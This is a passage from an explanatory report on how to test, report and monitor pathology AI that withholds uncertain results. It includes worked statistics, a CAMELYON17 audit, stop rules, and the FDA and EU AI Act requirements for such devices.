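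### Why another organ is an easy test

Researchers often test an anomaly filter with slides from another organ because these are plentiful. If the filter is meant for stomach biopsies, nearly every tile on a colon slide looks different from stomach. But a stomach biopsy with a lymphoma may consist mostly of ordinary stomach lining, and the tumour can resemble the dense inflammation common there.

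Suppose a stomach system's anomaly scores follow a bell curve, and its threshold flags 5% of in-scope slides. Scores for colon slides and stomach lymphomas have the same spread, but average four standard deviations higher for colon slides and only one higher for lymphomas. The system would flag 99% of the colon slides but only 26% of the lymphomas. On a test set of 90 colon slides and ten lymphomas, it would flag about 92 of the 100 anomalies, and a reader who saw only that total would not know that it misses most lymphomas.

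Real detectors also show this gap, though it is smaller. ZIO, for example, recognised pancreatic cancers better than rare lung cancers. A detector can also pick out slides from another laboratory by their stain rather than by the disease. A fairer test uses rare-disease slides from the same hospital, scanner and years as the in-scope slides, and reports the number detected for each disease.

### What to report

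A report on a system that withholds results should include at least:

- every case received, with the number lost at each step, from failed scans to missing reference diagnoses
- coverage and selective risk at the threshold fixed beforehand
- missed anomalies, meaning anomalous slides for which the system gave a result, as a share of all anomalous slides
- false flags, which the laboratory can count only if the system stores the results it withheld
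- all of these figures for each disease, hospital and scanner, with counts as well as percentages
- the accuracy of the final diagnoses from software and pathologists together, compared with that of pathologists working alone

The first item matters because leaving withheld cases out of the count can make a poor system look good. In this made-up example, two systems read the same 1,000 cases. Their automated results are final, and pathologists diagnose the withheld cases with a 5% error rate.

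| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 900 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 27 | 8 |
| Accuracy if withheld cases are dropped | 97% | 98% |
| Correct automated results, as a share of all cases | 87.3% | 39.2% |
| Cases for pathologists | 100 | 600 |
| Pathologists' errors on those cases | 5 | 30 |
| Wrong final diagnoses | 32 | 38 |

System B has the higher advertised accuracy, but it leads to more wrong diagnoses than System A and leaves pathologists with six times as many cases. If pathologists working alone would have made 35 errors, System A slightly reduces the number of errors and System B increases it.

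Comparing the systems at equal coverage would also expose the problem. If only two of System A's 400 most confident answers were wrong, its selective risk at 40% coverage would be 0.5%, compared with 2% for System B. A risk-coverage curve shows this comparison at every threshold, but it can't replace the last row of the table, which also depends on the pathologists.

### How many cancers a test needs

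A system that misses no cancers in a test may still miss some later. The calculation that bounded selective risk also works for the miss rate $r$. If the test includes $n$ independent cancers and the system misses none, the 95% upper bound follows from

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A bound of 0.1% therefore requires 2,995 cancers with no misses. One miss raises the number to about 4,700, and two misses raise it to about 6,300. These are one-sided bounds, and studies that report the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval need nearly 3,700 cancers with no misses.

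Few laboratories could collect 3,000 cancers from consecutive cases. In the NHS Wales evaluation, 40 of 848 cases were malignant. At that rate, they would need about 63,600 cases, or 75 evaluations of the same size. Developers can collect cancers from archives instead, as long as they still measure coverage and false flags on consecutive cases.

The calculation also depends on which cancers are counted. If flagged cancers count as not missed, the bound applies to the risk for any patient with cancer, provided that pathologists recognise the cancers that are flagged. For the same bound to apply only to cancers on which the system gives a result, the test needs 3,000 such cancers. If the system withholds its result on 20% of cancers, the test needs 3,750 in total.

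Several slides from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. A common correction divides the number of slides by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With four slides per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 slides are equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.25%.

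Rare diseases provide too few cases to establish an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate. If a system misses none of 30 cases of a rare lymphoma, the upper bound is still 9.5%. Hospitals can pool their cases, but for many diseases the count will remain small and the interval wide. A higher bound may also be enough where pathologists themselves miss more than one cancer in 1,000.

### The CAMELYON17 audit

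A November 2026 study by Ahmed and Namira shows how an overall figure can conceal failures on small lesions. They examined software that analyses only part of each lymph-node slide at high magnification. Its aim is to save computation rather than to withhold predictions, but they also tested a rule that resembles withholding, in which a quick first pass either settles the result for a slide or sends it for full analysis.

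The main test used 492 slides from five centres in the CAMELYON17 collection. The researchers left out each centre in turn, trained the models and chose the thresholds on the other four, then tested on the one left out. Of the slides, 76 had metastases larger than 2 millimetres, 62 had micrometastases (0.2 to 2 millimetres) and 36 had only isolated tumour cells (single cells or tiny clusters). The staging rules behind these labels count a patient whose nodes contain only isolated tumour cells as node-negative, so missing these cells usually matters less than missing a larger metastasis.

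The thresholds transferred badly even with full analysis of every slide. The model recognised all 76 slides with large metastases, 60 of the 62 with micrometastases and 23 of the 36 with isolated tumour cells. Its specificity was 72% overall but ranged from 29% to 98% between centres. At the centre with 29% specificity, the model ranked the slides almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999) but raised false alarms on 53 of the 75 negative slides.

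The researchers then tested SASHA, a published method that learns which areas of a slide to analyse. With 37.5% of the computation required for full analysis, its overall AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.931 when its own classifier used the whole slide. For telling isolated tumour cells from negative slides, the AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.563, which is close to chance. On slides with isolated tumour cells, the areas SASHA selected included 49.5% of the lesions that annotators had outlined, compared with 88.4% for a selection based on full analysis of the slide.

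The overall AUROC reflects only a small part of this loss because it averages over all positive slides. Only 36 of the 174 positive slides had isolated tumour cells, so a fall of 0.19 for that group lowers the overall figure by about 0.04. The size of the loss varied when the researchers retrained SASHA. In one of three training runs, chance could explain the extra loss on isolated tumour cells.

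For the quick first pass, Ahmed and Namira used conformal calibration to set a threshold below which the software released a slide as negative. They aimed to release at most 10% of the slides with small lesions, meaning micrometastases or isolated tumour cells. With SASHA's score, the software released 16 of the 98 such slides (16%). It exceeded the limit at two of the five centres, where it released 8 of 21 and 6 of 13. The calibration sets had only 11 to 16 slides with small lesions, and conformal calibration does not guarantee the limit at a new centre anyway.

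A score from a low-magnification model trained on outlined lesions did better, releasing only 2 of the 98 slides and meeting the target at every centre. But the specificity of the whole procedure fell from 72% to 53%, so more false alarms for pathologists would have offset some of the savings in computing time.

The researchers then settled on a modified version of the second rule and three criteria for success before running the rule once on 858 other slides. It met all three criteria. It released one of 130 slides with small lesions (0.8%, with an upper bound of 4.2%) and none of the 18 with isolated tumour cells, though with so few slides the upper bound for the latter is still 18.5%. The new slides came from the same group of hospitals, so the rule was not tested at an unfamiliar hospital.

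The miss rate was low largely because the rule released so few slides. Of the 15 it released as negative, one had a micrometastasis. It sent 517 of the 553 negative slides for full analysis, and nearly all of the saving came from recognising large metastases early. A laboratory could not tell from the miss rate alone that this rule would spare its pathologists almost none of the negative slides.

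### Monitoring after installation

A successful test shows that the system worked with the slides, scanners and software version in use at the time. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, recommend that regulators and health systems require strict version records, checks for changes in the data and in bias, and predefined conditions for retesting a device. They cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Monitoring should therefore be closest during the first year.

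The flag rate is the easiest measure to monitor because it requires no diagnoses. Suppose a system normally flags 20% of 500 cases a week. Chance gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, so a laboratory could investigate any week outside the range from 14.6% to 25.4%, three standard deviations either way. A fall can be as worrying as a rise, since a broken filter may pass everything. The laboratory should track each reason for flagging and each scanner separately, because a rise in anomaly flags can cancel out a fall in blur flags in the overall rate.

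Some changes in the flag rate are harmless. For example, a new clinic may send more patients with a rare disease, and the system would be right to flag more cases. A model can also make confident mistakes more often while the flag rate stays the same, which is harder to notice.

Only a review of answered cases can find those mistakes. Each week, the software could pick 5% of its answered cases at random and send them to a pathologist who doesn't see the automated result. At 400 answered cases a week, that is 20 extra reviews, or about 1,000 a year. If the error rate rose to 3%, the laboratory would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error within 99 reviews, or about five weeks. Missed cancers are much rarer, so it makes sense to review a larger share of the benign results and weight the counts to correct for the uneven sampling. Later biopsies and corrected reports will reveal further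 misses, but often months later.

A laboratory should plan to pause clinical use of the system when it introduces a new scanner or stain. It can scan the same few hundred slides on the old and new machines and compare the scores, flags and diagnoses slide by slide. For a new stain, it can compare neighbouring sections cut from the same blocks. It should then recalibrate the system on one group of patients and check the result on another, while the system runs silently. If the recalibrated system refers too many cases to pathologists, the developers may have to retrain the model.

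Changing an authorised product may also need the regulator's agreement. In the US, a manufacturer can describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan. US federal regulations (eCFR) include a category of radiology software whose design specifications contain such planned changes. Abulibdeh and colleagues regard these plans as a starting point and suggest that health systems also check tools against local standards.

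The conditions for switching the system off should be written down before it goes live, and one named person on each shift should have the authority to do it. Automated results should stop at once if the morning check fails, if a scanner or software version is untested, if the flag rate is outside its usual range for no known reason, or if pathologists can't clear the queue of flagged cases on time. If the system misses a cancer, results for similar cases should stop until someone has found the cause.

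Random review needs a numerical limit. Suppose the expected error rate is 1%, and the laboratory stops the system whenever it finds three or more errors in a block of 100 reviews. A block will trigger a stop 88% of the time if the error rate has risen to 5%, and 8% of the time if it is still 1%. Over ten blocks a year, the laboratory would therefore have a 56% chance of stopping the system at least once even though its error rate had not changed. For this reason, a stop should lead to an investigation and a larger sample before the laboratory decides whether to withdraw the system.

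### Few authorised devices have registered trials

Most AI devices reach the US market without public evidence of this kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. That count may be too high, because their own table lists four of the 34 trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had posted trial results. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure for 28 of the 34 devices, and something patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness or daily functioning, for three.

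The review covers all of medicine. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and pathology is not a separate category. The researchers looked for trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed unregistered studies and manufacturers' private tests. The other 1,323 devices may therefore have been tested, but hospitals have no registered trial to judge them by. The review also had no comparison group of devices without AI.

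Of the 34 trials, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose prospective studies of at least 500 participants around the time of clearance, followed by trials of at least 2,000 that measure patient outcomes. For a system meant to rule out cancer, even 2,000 participants would be too few to establish a very low miss rate. If 5% of them had cancer and the system missed none of those 100 cases, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 3%.

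### What US and EU rules require

In US regulations, the eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* defines this kind of device as software that evaluates scanned slides and gives the user information to help reach a diagnosis. Software that issued final diagnoses with no pathologist, like the two systems in the example, would not fit this definition. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Hematology and Pathology Devices; Classification of the Software Algorithm Device* (2023) placed the category in class II, the middle of three risk classes, with special controls.

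According to AGORA's summary of the rule, *21 CFR § 864.3750*, those controls cover detailed labelling, performance tests, a description of the software and a plan for managing risks. The summary lists no duty to withhold doubtful results. The College of American Pathologists notes in *FDA Down Classifies AI Software Algorithm Devices* that the controls also include a written statement to accompany the device. A system that withholds results must also be able to detect unsuitable slides, a task that a warning in the labelling leaves to the pathologist.

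After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report certain problems to the FDA, which keeps a database of adverse events. These reports depend on someone noticing an error, so a confident wrong answer that nobody reviews would not appear in them. They therefore cannot replace the random review described above.

In the EU, the AI Act adds requirements to existing product law. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, concludes that AI-enabled in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples from the body) are high-risk under the Act. The Act's provision on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any result and stop the system in a safe state. For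 pathology software, the natural safe state is to withhold every result.

Article 14 doesn't require software to withhold a result. Providers may build in oversight measures where technically feasible, which could include withholding, but they could also rely on measures that the hospital carries out.

These oversight duties do not yet bind pathology software. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The delay comes from an amendment of 8 July 2026, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

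Until August 2028, the EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostics remains the main law for such software. It already requires manufacturers to state a product's intended purpose, provide evidence of its performance and monitor it after sale.
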